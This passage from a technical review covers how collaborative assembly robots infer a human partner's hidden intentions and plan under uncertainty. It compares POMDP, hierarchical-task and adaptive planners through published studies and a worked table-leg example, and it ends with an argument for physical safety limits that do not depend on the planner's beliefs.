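*Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) handles this problem for robots that look for objects from several positions. Its model allows for the possibility that a new observation is not independent of earlier ones, so repeated views from similar places add little. In the leg example, suppose there is an even chance that the second report just repeats the first. Two reports of "not attaching" then leave a probability of 0.17 that the person is attaching the leg. This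 is just above one in six, so the robot should wait. A camera on the other side of the bench would help more than a third look from the same place.

#### Beliefs go out of date

The example so far assumes that the person does not change activity between looks. Suppose instead that someone who is holding a leg starts to attach it with probability 0.2 between one moment and the next. After the first "not attaching", the chance that the person is attaching the leg rises from 0.25 to 0.40 before the second look, and the second "not attaching" lowers it to 0.13. The robot may still move in, but only immediately, because the chance rises to 0.30 if it waits one more moment without looking. The transition probabilities therefore limit how long the robot can rely on each look.

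### Toys, table legs and ballpoint pens

Researchers have applied these ideas to assembly since the early 2010s, with different assumptions about what the robot cannot see. In *Modeling structured activity to support human-robot collaboration*, Hawkins, Bansal and colleagues built a system in which an arm delivers bins of wooden toy parts to a person making one of two models. The robot has no information about which model the person chose and has only noisy evidence about when each step begins and ends. The group's previous paper, *Probabilistic Human Action Prediction and Wait-sensitive Planning for Responsive Human-robot Collaboration*, covered only tasks with a fixed order of steps.

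Hawkins and colleagues describe the task as a tree in which some groups of steps must all happen and others are alternatives, only one of which happens. Their program combines this tree with typical durations for each step and the tracked position of the person's hand. A reach near a bin counts as evidence that the person is using that bin. The model also includes a chance that the tracker has failed and is returning arbitrary positions. Because the program reconsiders the whole history at every moment, a missing later step can reveal that an earlier detection was wrong. The robot then delivers bins so as to keep the expected waiting time low, giving extra weight to long waits.

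One study ran 50 simulated trials in each of four conditions, combining an accurate or a poor detector with high or low confidence in it. The bins were about 15 cm apart, and the error in hand position was typically 1 cm for the accurate detector and 20 cm for the poor one. When the robot had high confidence in the accurate detector, it delivered the right bins after a single reach, and the person hardly waited. When it had high confidence in the poor detector, it sometimes fetched the next two bins for the wrong model, which caused the longest waits. With low confidence, the robot hedged by bringing bins for both models.

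In a small test with a real arm, with only three trials per condition, the results differed from the simulation. High confidence led to shorter waits even with the poor detector, averaging 15.6 seconds compared with 21.1 for low confidence. Three trials could easily miss the rare long wait that hurt the overconfident robot's performance in simulation, and Hawkins and colleagues call for more tests.

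#### A helper that can barely see

By contrast, Mangin, Roncone and Scassellati (2017), in *How to be Helpful?*, let their robot observe almost nothing. A Baxter robot helped people screw together a miniature table with four legs and 16 screws. It could bring parts and tools, hold a part steady, clear things away or wait. It could not observe how far the work had got, what was on the bench, or whether the person wanted parts held. Its only observations were its own failures, such as an empty gripper, and error signals from the person. Silence was also evidence, because people who did not object probably agreed.

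In one session, the robot put the probability that the person wanted parts held at 0.42. After it held a part twice without objection, the probability rose to 0.86 and soon afterwards to 1. In another session, the probability was 0.35 when the robot tried to hold a part. The person pressed the error button, the probability fell to 0.03, and the robot did not try again. The robot's offers to hold parts therefore served both as help and as a way to learn what the person wanted.

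Designers of such a system have to assign rewards and penalties to outcomes and actions. Mangin and colleagues gave 100 points for finishing, 10 for each completed subtask and 10 for respecting the preference. They deducted 15 for a missing part or an uncleared object, 2 for each hold and 1 for most other actions. In simulated work on one leg, the resulting policy beat both "always hold" and "never hold" for most mixtures of preferences. In the live test, the four participants took 649 seconds on average when the robot was meant to hold parts and 747 when it was not. That difference reflects the benefit of an extra pair of grippers more than the benefit of keeping probabilities over what the person is doing.

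#### Intentions from the design file

Both of these systems need someone to describe the task by hand. *Probabilistic Decision Model for Adaptive Task Planning in Human-Robot Collaborative Assembly* (Cramer, Kellens and Demeester, 2021) derives the possible assembly orders automatically from the product's computer-aided design data. For a table, the design file would show that the legs can go on in any order but that a foot needs a leg to attach to. The orders form a graph, and the worker's intention is a path through it. The robot cannot see this path, so it updates the probability of each possible path based on the parts and tools it sees the worker handle.

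The test product was a six-part ballpoint pen, and no robot took part. Saborío, Vinci and colleagues (2025) criticize this in *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants*. They add that the model has the person and robot take turns at the same kind of action, with no physical failures or delays. In their own system, they tried to include what was missing.

### The insect hotel

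In the system that Saborío and colleagues built, a worker assembles one of two types of insect hotel, a small wooden structure that shelters insects. The two types share some parts but not all. A mobile robot watches through two overhead cameras, one above the worker's stock of parts and one above the assembly, and fetches missing parts from a storage area. Nobody tells the robot which type the worker is building, which parts are missing or how far the work has progressed. The team ran the system on a physical robot, but the measurements come from simulation.

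The rewards make the robot cautious. It loses 0.5 each time it looks. When it delivers a part, it gains 2 if it has enough information and the part is useful, loses 2 in less favourable cases, and loses 10 if it acts without enough information. The worker's side of the model adds 2 for each part assembled and 5 for a finished hotel, and subtracts 2 whenever a part is missing. As a result, the robot usually brings shared parts first and waits for more evidence before bringing a part that fits only one type.

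The first experiment varied the accuracy of the sensors. It used smaller hotels of four parts, with a random starting stock and a random type, and averaged 100 runs for each setting. The planner simulated possible futures before each step, and with 256 simulations or more the hotels were finished consistently even when the sensors were very inaccurate. Returns rose as the sensors improved. The lowest accuracy, 0.5, represents maximum uncertainty, but the robot can still complete a hotel there by delivering parts without recognising the person's intentions. Returns are therefore a better measure of intention recognition than completion. Simulated errors of this kind also tend to be independent from one look to the next, so looking again helps the robot more than it would if a camera were blocked.

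The second experiment used six-part hotels in a simulated workshop. In the scenario that Saborío and colleagues describe in detail, the worker was building type A, and the yellow, dark green and black parts were missing. The robot brought yellow, which both types need, and watched some more. It then brought dark green, which only type A needs, and left black, which belongs to type B, in storage. This choice followed from the rewards and the model of the worker, not from a rule.

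All 20 runs of this scenario succeeded, in a mean time of 344 seconds, but the worker spent 227 of those seconds waiting for parts. The robot took 192 seconds to search for and carry parts, and planning added to the delay. Saborío and colleagues call the platform highly experimental and note that the robot drove slowly for safety. They compared two POMDP planners in the sensor test, but they did not compare the assistant with a robot that fetched every missing part at once, or with one that asked the worker which hotel they were making. The runs show that the robot can infer the type of hotel, but not that this saves the worker time.

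The system's cameras also detect only coloured parts, not the worker's hands, so the robot learns of an action only after a part has left the stock or appeared in the assembly. When the robot delivers parts from elsewhere, this delay means a longer wait. It would matter more at the shared bench, where a person attaching leg 3 would look idle to the robot until the leg was on. Saborío and colleagues also describe cases that go less smoothly. If all the parts specific to one type are missing, the robot brings one, watches whether the worker uses it, and if not, tries the other type. If the worker is slow or stops, it brings the missing parts anyway.

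### Where the probabilities come from

Someone has to supply the probabilities and rewards in these models. Saborío and Hertzberg, whose model underlies the insect-hotel system, wrote both the rewards and the simulated worker by hand. Their worker picks which component to inspect first with probability one half, and succeeds at a task according to an assigned level of expertise. Few factories have measured such probabilities. Probabilities are harder to supply when designers add hidden states that are difficult to define or measure. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, describes an earlier POMDP that made the person's trust in the robot a hidden state. In *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications*, Yusuf, Nasir and Khan (2026) include the worker's motivation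 and aggression on three-point scales in a model that also governs how much room the robot leaves the worker. They tested the model on a simulated case.

The decision often depends little on the exact numbers. In the leg example, the robot needs two reports of "not attaching" for any starting probability between 0.47 and 0.80. With the starting probability fixed at 0.6, it also needs two for any camera that misses between 12% and 33% of attachments. A designer who can estimate these figures only roughly can still get the right policy. A planner that trusts every reading also relies on an assumed error rate, which is zero.

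Some of the numbers can also come from data. Hawkins and colleagues took the duration of each step from training recordings, and a team can measure how often its own camera confuses holding with attaching. The assumption that errors are independent matters more than either number, as the blocked view shows, and is harder to check.

Measurement cannot determine the rewards. With a penalty of −10 and a reward of +2, the robot moves in whenever the risk is below one in six, which might be acceptable for a bumped table leg but not for a crushed finger. If the penalty were −1,000, the risk would have to be below 0.2%, and the camera in the example would have to return "not attaching" five times in a row with independent errors. A camera with a blocked view could never provide five such independent readings. This is a good reason to prevent injuries with limits on the robot's speed and force, which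 do not depend on the belief, and to use the POMDP to decide what is helpful.

### Computing while someone waits

Exact solutions can be computed only for very small problems. A plan of several steps has a first action, then a further plan for each possible observation. With three actions and two observations, there are 3 plans of one step, 27 of two steps, 2,187 of three and 14,348,907 of four. Solvers discard plans that are never the best, but Lauri and colleagues still put the limit of exact methods at a few dozen states. The toy trucks that Saborío and Hertzberg used as their test product gave more than 10¹¹ states. Six containers holding 0 to 15 parts each already allow 16.8 million combinations.

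Planners for larger problems work during the task and consider only the current belief. The widely used planner POMCP represents the belief as a collection of sampled situations, called particles. It simulates many futures from them and picks the action with the best average result. On the toy trucks, POMCP needed 1,024 simulated futures before each step to finish every time, while RAGE, the planner that Saborío and Hertzberg prefer, needed 512.

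Long delays between an action and its reward make this kind of search hard. The robot loses 2 points as soon as it restocks a container, but the 5 points for a finished truck may come many steps later, so a short simulation includes only the penalty. RAGE adds a bonus during simulation whenever a simulated future meets part of the goal, such as filling an empty container that the worker needs. Its average return on the trucks was −6.0, compared with −11.5 for POMCP. In one run, the robot also never restocked the yellow cabins, which neither truck uses.

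Other systems plan faster by simplifying the decision. Mangin and colleagues left rare events out of the search and computed a new policy if one happened. The kitchen robot in *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* plans as if all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. A robot that plans this way will never act only to gather information, because it expects to learn it anyway. This did little harm in the kitchen, because the robot could see the person's position and held object at every step.

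Updating a belief about what the person is doing takes much less computation than choosing the best action for that belief. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), a review of robots that work in contact with people, reports that systems often pair a fast belief update with a simpler controller. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), a person and a robot assemble four pairs of waterproof connectors. The person lines up the pairs in any order, and the robot tracks the person's intention so that it can push the aligned pairs together. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), the robot keeps a probability for each remaining task and changes its target only when its confidence passes a threshold, which stops it from switching back and forth. These methods don't calculate exactly how much an observation is worth, but they run fast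 enough to keep up with the work.

### People the model leaves out

Bayes' rule updates each probability by multiplying it, so a possibility that starts at zero, or is left off the robot's list, stays at zero whatever the robot observes. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), which concerns household robot arms that a person steers with a joystick, stresses that the person's true goal has to be among the goals the robot considers.

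Suppose the robot's list has two entries, attaching leg 3 at slot 2 and attaching it at slot 3, but the person is moving the leg out of the way. The two probabilities must still add up to 1. If each movement fits slot 3 twice as well as slot 2, five movements raise the robot's confidence in slot 3 from 50% to 97%, although neither entry is right. The divisor *η* can partly guard against this because it is small when every entry fits badly. A designer can have the robot stop or ask when *η* stays small.

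Even with a complete list of goals, the robot needs a model of how a person with a given goal behaves. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) makes this point about a partner whose goal and way of deciding are both unknown. Allowing for small random changes in the model helps a little. Mangin and colleagues gave every feature of the state a low probability of changing by itself, so that the robot would not get stuck in a wrong belief if, for example, the person fetched a part unasked.

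You, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, focus on how to model the person's behaviour. A sensible person's actions depend on what the robot does, and the robot's plan depends on what the person does, so neither can be worked out first. The researchers therefore start by assuming that the person also controls the robot, and compute how good each joint action would be. They then drop this assumption and model the person as choosing at random among the better actions, with a temperature setting that controls how often the person picks a worse one. The robot plans against the whole range of resulting behaviour, for every goal on its list.

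The test was a computer game on a small grid, in which a person and a robot had to repair two broken devices together. The person fetched the parts from a toolbox, and the robot did not know which device the person preferred to repair first. Simulated partners behaved rather erratically, at a temperature of 0.5. Ten people then played eight rounds with each of three versions of the robot.

| Temperature in the robot's model of the person | Success with simulated partners | Success with people | Time to compute the plan |
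|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always a best action) | 14% | 16% | 101 seconds |
| 0.3 | 79% | 81% | 2,280 seconds |
| 0.5 | 87% | 75% | 6,465 seconds |

Much of the gap came from a common mistake: people forgot to pick up a part and had to go back for it. The robot that expected only best actions could not account for this and got stuck repeating itself, while the other two usually recovered. Robots that planned for one exactly predictable partner did even worse, succeeding in 3% of games across all the simulated partners. With real people, the last two versions differed by 6 points over 80 rounds each, which is too small a difference to show which temperature suits people better.

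This protects the robot against people who pursue a listed goal clumsily, but the model still doesn't cover people with an unlisted goal. The computation is also slow, taking almost two hours in the longest case for a grid of twelve cells.

#### What the person has not seen

Most of these models also assume that the person sees everything. *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* drops this assumption. Its planner keeps a second copy of the world, which records each object as the person last saw it. The planner updates an object's entry only after the object has been in the person's 120-degree field of view for three time steps. The robot can predict that someone who has been chopping onions with their back to the grill will act on old information about the grill. The robot may take a longer path, or pause in front of the person, so that they notice what it is carrying.

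A person bent over leg 3 may not notice the robot putting leg 2 into slot 4, and may then pick up leg 4 and head for the same slot. A robot that models only the person's intentions would treat this as a strange choice, but it could predict the mistake if it also modeled what they had seen.

In simulations of six kitchen layouts, the planner that accounted for the person's view finished in 152.1 actions on average, compared with 165.1 for one that assumed the person could see everything. In a study with 27 people, it narrowed the gap between what they had seen and the real state of the kitchen, and they had to interrupt and correct themselves less often. Both effects appeared in only one of the two layouts. In the other, a central island gave people a view of nearly everything, so there was little for the robot to show them. The program moved each participant's figure along the shortest path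 to the chosen subtask, so the robot's model of their movements was correct by design. Some participants found the robot's detours confusing.

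## Adapting as the person works

The planners described so far all need a model of the person. HCP-ASP assumes the person does what the robot asks, and a POMDP needs probabilities for what the person will do next. Other planners need much less. The designer describes the product and the order in which its parts can go together, and a camera tracks what the person does. Whenever the robot is free, it chooses its next action based on the current state of the work.

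### A partner the robot cannot command

Many assembly planners write a schedule for both the person and the robot. Giacomuzzo and colleagues agree that this can be effective, but object that the person has to follow the schedule, which can make the work slower and less natural. If the schedule gives leg 3 to the person and they reach for the stamp instead, the robot has to correct them or discard the schedule. A planner that never assigned leg 3 to anyone registers that the stamp is in use and picks something else for the robot.

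Workers have reasons to prefer a robot that adapts as they work. Riedelbauch's (2020) University of Bayreuth thesis, *Dynamic Task Sharing for Flexible Human-Robot Teaming under Partial Workspace Observability*, cites earlier findings that influence over the process can make workers more satisfied, and that people with no part in the decisions may be less aware of their surroundings. That awareness matters for safety because someone may have to press the emergency stop. People in small companies also have to leave the bench, for instance to take a delivery, and a robot that makes its own choices can carry on without them.

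Speech is not always available either. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a bricklayer who wears hearing protection on a noisy building site. When rain stops the outdoor work, the crew moves inside to put up drywall. The robot can discover this change only by seeing the bricklayer reach for screws.

The best argument for adapting is that wrong predictions do little lasting damage. If the robot wrongly predicts what the person will do next, it chooses one action poorly, then bases its next choice on what actually happened. This works only if the robot recognises what happened, so adapting shifts much of the difficulty from prediction to perception.

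A robot can also treat people as too unpredictable. In the grid game of You and colleagues, participants most often preferred the robot that modeled people as moderately erratic. The researchers suggest that a robot that plans for very erratic people may seem indecisive.

### A product as a tree of subtasks

These planners describe the product with a hierarchical task model, also called a hierarchical task network. The model is a tree whose root represents the whole product, the nodes below it subtasks, and the leaves single actions such as placing a rail. Unlike HCP-ASP's tree, this one branches according to how the work is divided and contains no plan.

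Each subtask has an ordering rule. In DECAF, the children of a sequential node must happen one at a time from left to right. Those of an independent node also happen one at a time, but in any order. Those of a parallel node can happen in any order and at the same time. For the table, the four legs would go under a parallel node, which permits all 24 orders of attaching them without listing each one. The leg without a foot would be a sequential node, with the leg attached first and then the foot.

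Writing such a tree takes expertise. *Hierarchical Task Planning for Human-Robot Collaborative Assembly* (Pegoraro, Giacomuzzo and colleagues, 2025) derives it from annotated videos of successful assemblies. The program treats one action as a requirement for another if the first was complete before the second began in every video. The result depends on how varied the videos are. If every worker happens to attach leg 1 before leg 3, the program will treat leg 1 as a requirement for leg 3, although the legs can go on in either order.

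### DECAF and the four events

Giacomuzzo and colleagues tested DECAF on the assembly of IKEA's Ivar chair, which their model divides into ten actions. Either partner can place the four rails, and the two carry the left side of the chair together. Only the robot brings the screws, which lie far from the person, and only the person tightens them and fits the seat.

DECAF links each action to one object and estimates which object the person is reaching for. An object's probability rises as the person's hand moves closer to it and lines up with it. DECAF updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, allowing for people who switch objects, then passes only the most probable object to the planner. The planner's description of the situation doesn't include the probability, so once the person's action counts as detected, the planner treats a weak guess the same as a near certainty.

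DECAF's planner uses a discrete-event Markov decision process, in which the state changes only when one of four events occurs: the person finishes an action, the robot finishes one, the camera program detects what the person is doing, or the person changes their mind. An ordinary Markov decision process updates the state at every tick of a clock, which is awkward when one partner's action lasts several times as long as the other's. DECAF's state records which actions are complete, untried or failed, what the person is doing if the robot has detected it, and how long each partner has been at work. Every unit of elapsed time carries a penalty, so the best policy is the one that finishes the assembly fastest.

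Giacomuzzo and colleagues solved this model in two ways. The first method builds a graph of all reachable states using typical durations, finds the fastest route from each state, and stores the results in a look-up table. The graph leaves out failures and changes of mind, and quickly grows too large as actions are added. The second method is reinforcement learning, in which a program is trained on simulated assemblies and gradually learns to favour choices that finish the assembly sooner.

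In simulations of 1,000 assemblies per setting, without failures or changes of mind, the learned policy matched the look-up table. It beat a greedy planner, which always takes the shortest available job, by 1% on the chair and by at most 6% on invented tasks of 8 to 32 actions. When the simulated person had a 10% chance of changing their mind during each action, the chair took 135 time steps, and at 40% it took 151. Action failures slowed assembly more, to 149 steps at a 10% failure rate and 210 at 40%. The greedy planner was not run under these conditions, so the benefit of learning to expect such events is unknown. A separate policy was also trained for each rate of changing one's mind, an advantage that a robot in a factory could not have.

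Ten volunteers, seven of them robotics experts, assembled the real chair once alone and twice with a robot arm. They were faster on average with the robot, even though it ran below its top speed and carrying the chair's side together took longer than carrying it alone. The experiment did not test the arm with another planner, so the gain may come from having any helper. Practice may also explain some of the gain, since Giacomuzzo and colleagues do not report whether participants built the chair alone first.

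Participants found the work less physically demanding with the robot, but some found it more mentally demanding. The robot never spoke, so they did not have to answer questions, but they typically had to pause and watch the arm to find out what it was about to do. Some were surprised by its choices because they expected it to place all the screws and then all the rails, whereas the planner optimizes only for time. Others wanted it to do the jobs that were awkward for them to reach.

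### UHTP and what E-UHTP adds

UHTP (User-aware Hierarchical Task Planning), from the Georgia Institute of Technology, chooses the robot's actions without a trained policy. It labels each leaf of the task tree with which partner can do that action and how long that partner takes. When the robot is free, UHTP copies the tree for each action the robot could start, deletes what that choice rules out, and estimates how long the remaining work would take. The robot starts the action with the lowest estimate.

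For jobs that can overlap, Pegoraro and colleagues estimate the time as the midpoint between a best case, in which the partners work in parallel as much as possible, and a worst case, in which all the jobs happen in sequence. In an example with invented numbers, legs 1 and 3 are in place and, leaving the foot aside, three jobs remain. Only the robot can attach leg 2, which takes 30 seconds, and only the person can attach leg 4, which takes 20. Either can stamp the logo, the person in 10 seconds and the robot in 20, and each is equally likely to do it.

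| Robot's next action | Robot's share (s) | Person's share (s) | Best case (s) | Worst case (s) | Estimate (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attach leg 2 | 30 + ½ × 20 = 40 | 20 + ½ × 10 = 25 | 40 | 65 | 52.5 |
| Stamp the logo | 30 + 20 = 50 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 60 |

The robot attaches leg 2 and leaves the stamp for later, because the person may get to it first and would do it faster. So the planner does make a small prediction about the person, which is the probability that they will take each shared job. Pegoraro and colleagues assume these probabilities are known and suggest updating them between runs.

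Ramachandruni and Chernova (2022) compared the UHTP planner with a robot that followed a fixed sequence. Participants built power drills in two colours and chose which colour to build first, so the robot had to work out which parts to bring. For the 30 participants in the analysis, the mean time for four drills was about 10% lower with UHTP (392.6) than with the fixed sequence (435.6). Participants also reported a slightly lower workload with UHTP (11.1 compared with 11.9) and fewer deliveries of the wrong part. The fixed sequence could not respond to the person's choice of colour, but a conditional plan would have had a branch for each colour, so the study does not show whether adapting is better than planning in advance.

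UHTP cannot handle actions that need both partners at once, or actions that fail, as Giacomuzzo, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025) point out in *E-UHTP*. Their extended planner, E-UHTP, handles both. Only the person can start a joint action, and the robot joins in after finishing its current job. When an action fails, E-UHTP removes it from the tree and inserts a recovery action, such as picking up a dropped part. The original action returns to the tree after the recovery, and nothing that depends on it can start until it succeeds. Each time the robot is free, it chooses its next action from the current tree.

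In simulation, E-UHTP finished a chair in every run at failure rates from 10% to 50%, with the mean time rising from 27 to 46 seconds. The simulation's design makes this result unsurprising. Every failure had a recovery action, the robot always detected failures, and it could retry until it succeeded. Against simpler planners, with a simulated person who acted at random, the margins were small:

| Simulated task | E-UHTP | Shortest job first | Random choice |
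|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 22.2 | 22.5 | 23.0 |
| 16 actions | 172.3 | 178.8 | 187.4 |
| 32 actions | 331.1 | 340.7 | 344.3 |

E-UHTP saved 2% to 4% over the shortest-job rule, similar to DECAF's margin. In the drill study, adapting saved about 10% over a robot that could not respond to the person. On this evidence, most of the benefit comes from responding to what the person has chosen rather than from finding the best order for the robot's jobs.

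### When several next steps are possible

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robustifying Long-term Human-Robot Collaboration through an Intent- and Progress-Aware Framework*, built a robot that tracks the person's actions and the progress of the assembly together. In their toy car example, a person who reaches for a connector is about to need a tube, but whether they need a short or long one depends on what they have already built.

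To track progress, the system detects the parts with a depth camera and matches their relative positions to a model of the finished car. Assembly rules then limit which parts can come next, and a small neural network ranks the candidates. Another program predicts the person's upper-body movement over the next few moments and classifies it as getting connectors, getting screws, getting wheels or no action. The system uses the task knowledge to choose what help to give and the predicted movement to decide when to give it. A spoken command such as "long" or "stop" overrides both.

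The latest version of the work reports 720 trials with ten participants. It compares vision alone, speech alone and the two combined, each with a robot that predicted what help to give and with one that followed a fixed sequence. The full system, with combined sensing and prediction, succeeded in 91.8% of trials on average. Tasks took 15.9% less time with it than with neither feature. When vision and speech were combined, prediction reduced the time by 9% to 13% depending on the stage, which is close to the saving in the drill study.

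In the middle stage of the car assembly, the person could choose between several orders, so a possible step was not always the intended one. At least 97% of the steps the system proposed were possible. But with prediction and vision alone, the robot succeeded in only 50% of trials at that stage, compared with 81% for speech alone and 96% for the two combined. Prediction hardly helped the robot that relied on vision, since it succeeded in 48% of trials with a fixed sequence. This is a serious problem for working without speech, at least where the product leaves the person a real choice.

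Yu and colleagues tested the system on only one toy car, and a new product would need its own model, ordering rules and training examples. While the system runs, it adapts its movement predictions to each user. This reduced the prediction error by 19% but raised action recognition accuracy only from 96.17% to 96.26%.

### A camera on the robot's arm

DECAF and the system by Yu and colleagues use cameras that watch the bench. To keep costs low for small companies, Riedelbauch used one camera mounted near the robot's hand and a laser scanner that locates people around the workspace. The robot sees only the part of the bench its hand is facing and relies on memory for the rest.

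The robot attaches a certainty between 0 and 1 to each part it remembers. The value returns to 1 whenever the camera sees the part in place. Otherwise it falls at every time step:

`new certainty = old certainty − λ × reach × relevance`

*Reach* is 1 if a person can take the part without leaning far forward, and drops to 0 at the farthest point they can reach. *Relevance* is 1 if the next steps need the part, 0.5 if only later steps do, and 0 if no step does. The designer sets *λ*, which determines how fast the robot's certainty in its memory falls. With *λ* at 0.1, the certainty of a stamp that is needed now and within the person's reach falls to 0.5 after five steps. The certainty of leg 2, which is on the robot's side and out of the person's reach, stays at 1 however long the camera looks elsewhere.

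The robot scores each operation by multiplying the certainties of the parts it needs, and prefers operations with high scores. It also tracks how certain it is that an empty place is still empty. If slot 2 was empty when the camera last saw it and a person has been standing next to it since, that certainty falls and the robot has reason to look there again. When the robot sees a finished step, it can also infer that every step that must come before it is finished. In the table, a foot in place would imply that its leg is attached, even if the robot never asked for that leg. The certainty measures how far to trust an old observation, but unlike a POMDP's belief, it does not spread over possible explanations, so it does not show where a missing part has gone.

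Riedelbauch simulated 3,240 runs with people who followed different working habits. On tasks without a shared tool, a robot that always relied fully on its memory failed in 37% to 51% of the operations it attempted, mostly because the part was gone. Robots that relied less on their memory of a part as it aged, or discarded it at once, failed in 4% to 9%. When the robot and the person needed the same tool, failures rose to 13% to 18% even if the robot relied less on older memories. The choice of *λ* had little effect on how much of the work the robot did, because a failed grasp takes little time.

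The team finished about 30% faster than the person alone, and reached about 90% of the speed-up that an optimal schedule for both partners would allow. The gain drops to 23% on three tasks and 10% on a fourth if the measured time includes the time the robot takes to find out that the work is complete. For some combinations of task and working habit, a robot that chose at random did better, because the person moved between distant places faster than the robot could adapt.

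Riedelbauch's robot can also send messages to a smartphone, for instance to ask for help with a joint operation. If nobody answers, it turns to another operation and comes back later. But the system assumes that people make only moves that the task model contains, so the robot cannot detect or repair the error if someone undoes a finished step or puts a part in the wrong place.

### Planning before or during the work

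Rizwan planned in advance mainly because replanning kept the person waiting. The adaptive planners avoid this wait by computing only the robot's next action or by learning a policy beforehand.

| Planner | Computing before the work | Computing during the work | When the person changes their mind | Promise of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCP-ASP | the whole tree | none | the next look or question may catch it | yes, if the model's assumptions hold |
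| Online POMDP planner | little | many simulated futures before each step | the next observation shifts the belief | none; it maximises expected reward |
| DECAF | training a policy | very little | the robot waits for a new detection, then chooses again | none; the policy finished in simulation |
| E-UHTP | little once the task tree exists | one estimate for each available action | the robot chooses again when next free | only as good as the task tree |
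| Riedelbauch's system | little once the task graph exists | scores for the available operations | it checks doubtful parts and drops failed grasps | none if people leave the task model |

#### Where the computing time goes

DECAF adapts to the person but does nearly all its computing before the work begins. Its look-up table holds a plan for every state, as HCP-ASP's tree holds one for every result. The main difference is that HCP-ASP's tree continues from what a cooperative person does after a question, while DECAF's model lets the person start any feasible action at any time.

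DECAF has the same drawback as HCP-ASP for small batches, because it has to train a new policy for each product. E-UHTP needs only a new task tree. For a chair with ten actions, recalculating that tree for each available choice takes a few hundred additions at most, so the person would not notice the delay.

Other planners combine the two approaches. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning* describes a robot that plans for both partners but predicts the person's decisions, because it cannot command the person. The system in *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning* (2026) keeps its plan until it detects an unexpected change, then changes the plan as little as possible.

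#### Between the look and the move

Suppose the robot sees the person pick up leg 3 and starts towards slot 3 with leg 2. The person then puts leg 3 down and reaches for the stamp. A robot following HCP-ASP's tree would not respond to this change until its next sensing action or question. DECAF models a change of mind as an event, but assumes that it can happen only after the robot has detected the person's current action, and that detection takes a fixed, known time.

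In UHTP's algorithm, as printed in the E-UHTP paper, the planner removes an action from the tree as soon as the camera program recognises a different one. If the person puts leg 3 down unattached and picks up the stamp, UHTP would therefore record leg 3 as attached. E-UHTP first checks whether the action succeeded, which avoids this mistake if the check is correct. Pegoraro and colleagues mention handling changes of mind as a possible extension but did not test it.

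After each observation, a robot follows its planned movement for some time before it can adjust. Xu and colleagues' robots compute 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and carry out half of it before observing again. Longer stretches make the movement smoother but cause the robot to help too early more often. In a study with 16 participants, a robot that used longer stretches with a correction to suppress early starts finished faster and with fewer failures than a robot limited to short ones.

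*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) compares methods for choosing the robot's goal. One method chose a goal and then stopped monitoring the person's goal, while another kept adjusting as the person's goal changed. The robot that kept adjusting spent no time within 8 cm of the person, compared with 0.44% of the time for the other. However, it needed more computing, which slowed the robot and lengthened the whole trial. The people took about as long with every method.

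A person can also change which product to make, rather than just the next step. Ghose and colleagues' robot compares the person's past actions with known ways of reaching each goal. If none of the subsets of actions it is tracking fits any goal, it infers that the goal has changed, keeps the past actions most likely to be useful for the new goal, and plans again. The method outperformed earlier ones on cooking tasks with up to 30 recipes, but it assumes that the partners take turns and that the robot sees every action. The robot also cannot be sure that the person has switched goals as long as one subset of past actions still fits a goal.

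#### Who can promise a finished table

HCP-ASP's guarantee holds only if the person cooperates and the readings are correct. E-UHTP's only lookahead is an estimate of the remaining time, so any guarantee has to come from the task tree. If every order that the tree allows leads to a finished product, a bad choice by the robot can delay the assembly but can't prevent its completion. Simple assemblies such as the chair may well have this property.

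Suppose that leg 2 in slot 3 blocks the robot's arm from slot 4, and the person cannot reach the remaining leg. An adaptive planner could still put leg 2 in slot 3 because that is the quickest next step, and detect only afterwards that the assembly cannot be finished. HCP-ASP would avoid that order because it checks whether the arm can reach each slot while it builds its tree. A designer could add the constraint to the task tree, but only after noticing the problem.

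#### An experiment that would settle it

Rizwan's table would be a good test because neither partner can finish it alone. The same robot should build it under HCP-ASP, an online POMDP planner, DECAF, E-UHTP and the shortest-job rule, using the same cameras and recognition program each time, since recognition errors can outweigh the differences between planners. In the object-search study from *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), only 15.2% of the robot's wrong responses came from its learned policy, and most of the rest came from perception or from the person.

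In some sessions, a private signal would tell the participant to swap one part for another just after the robot had looked. Other sessions would use a layout in which an early choice blocks a later slot. Afterwards, the team would switch to a second table design and record how long each planner took to be ready for it.

Average completion time would probably not separate the planners. The drill study found a 10% difference with 30 participants. A 3% difference, typical of the simulations, would need roughly ten times as many people for the same confidence. The experimenters should also count unfinished tables, long waits and near-collisions. If the adaptive planners handle the sudden changes and finish the tables with a blocked slot, there is little reason to spend hours computing a tree. If they get stuck on the blocked slots and HCP-ASP does not, planning in advance is worth the hours of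 computation for products where this can happen, but the robot would still need a way to adapt when the person does something the tree doesn't cover.

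## Making physical safety independent of the robot's beliefs

Every planner described so far can be wrong about the person. HCP-ASP treats a misread slot as fact, a POMDP assigns no probability to an intention missing from its list, and DECAF passes on its best guess without the probability. To prevent injuries, safety engineers therefore add a separate layer that limits the arm's speed, force or distance from the person and can stop the arm whatever the planner has chosen.

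### The case for a separate layer

The best argument for this layer is that it solves an easier problem. To avoid hurting someone, the robot does not need to know whether they are holding leg 3 or attaching it. It only needs to measure how far away the nearest part of their body is, or keep the arm too slow and weak to hurt them. A limit on force works even if the robot has not detected the person at all.

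A simple safety layer is also easier to test. An engineer can use a timer and a force gauge to check that the arm stops within 0.3 seconds and stays under its force limit. Nobody can test a planner this way for every situation, and the planner changes whenever someone retrains it or computes a new tree.

A safety scanner can trigger a stop when it loses its view, but if a forearm blocks a recognition program's view, the program may still return "not attaching", and the planner may act on that result. Larger penalties for collisions do not solve this, as the earlier leg example showed.

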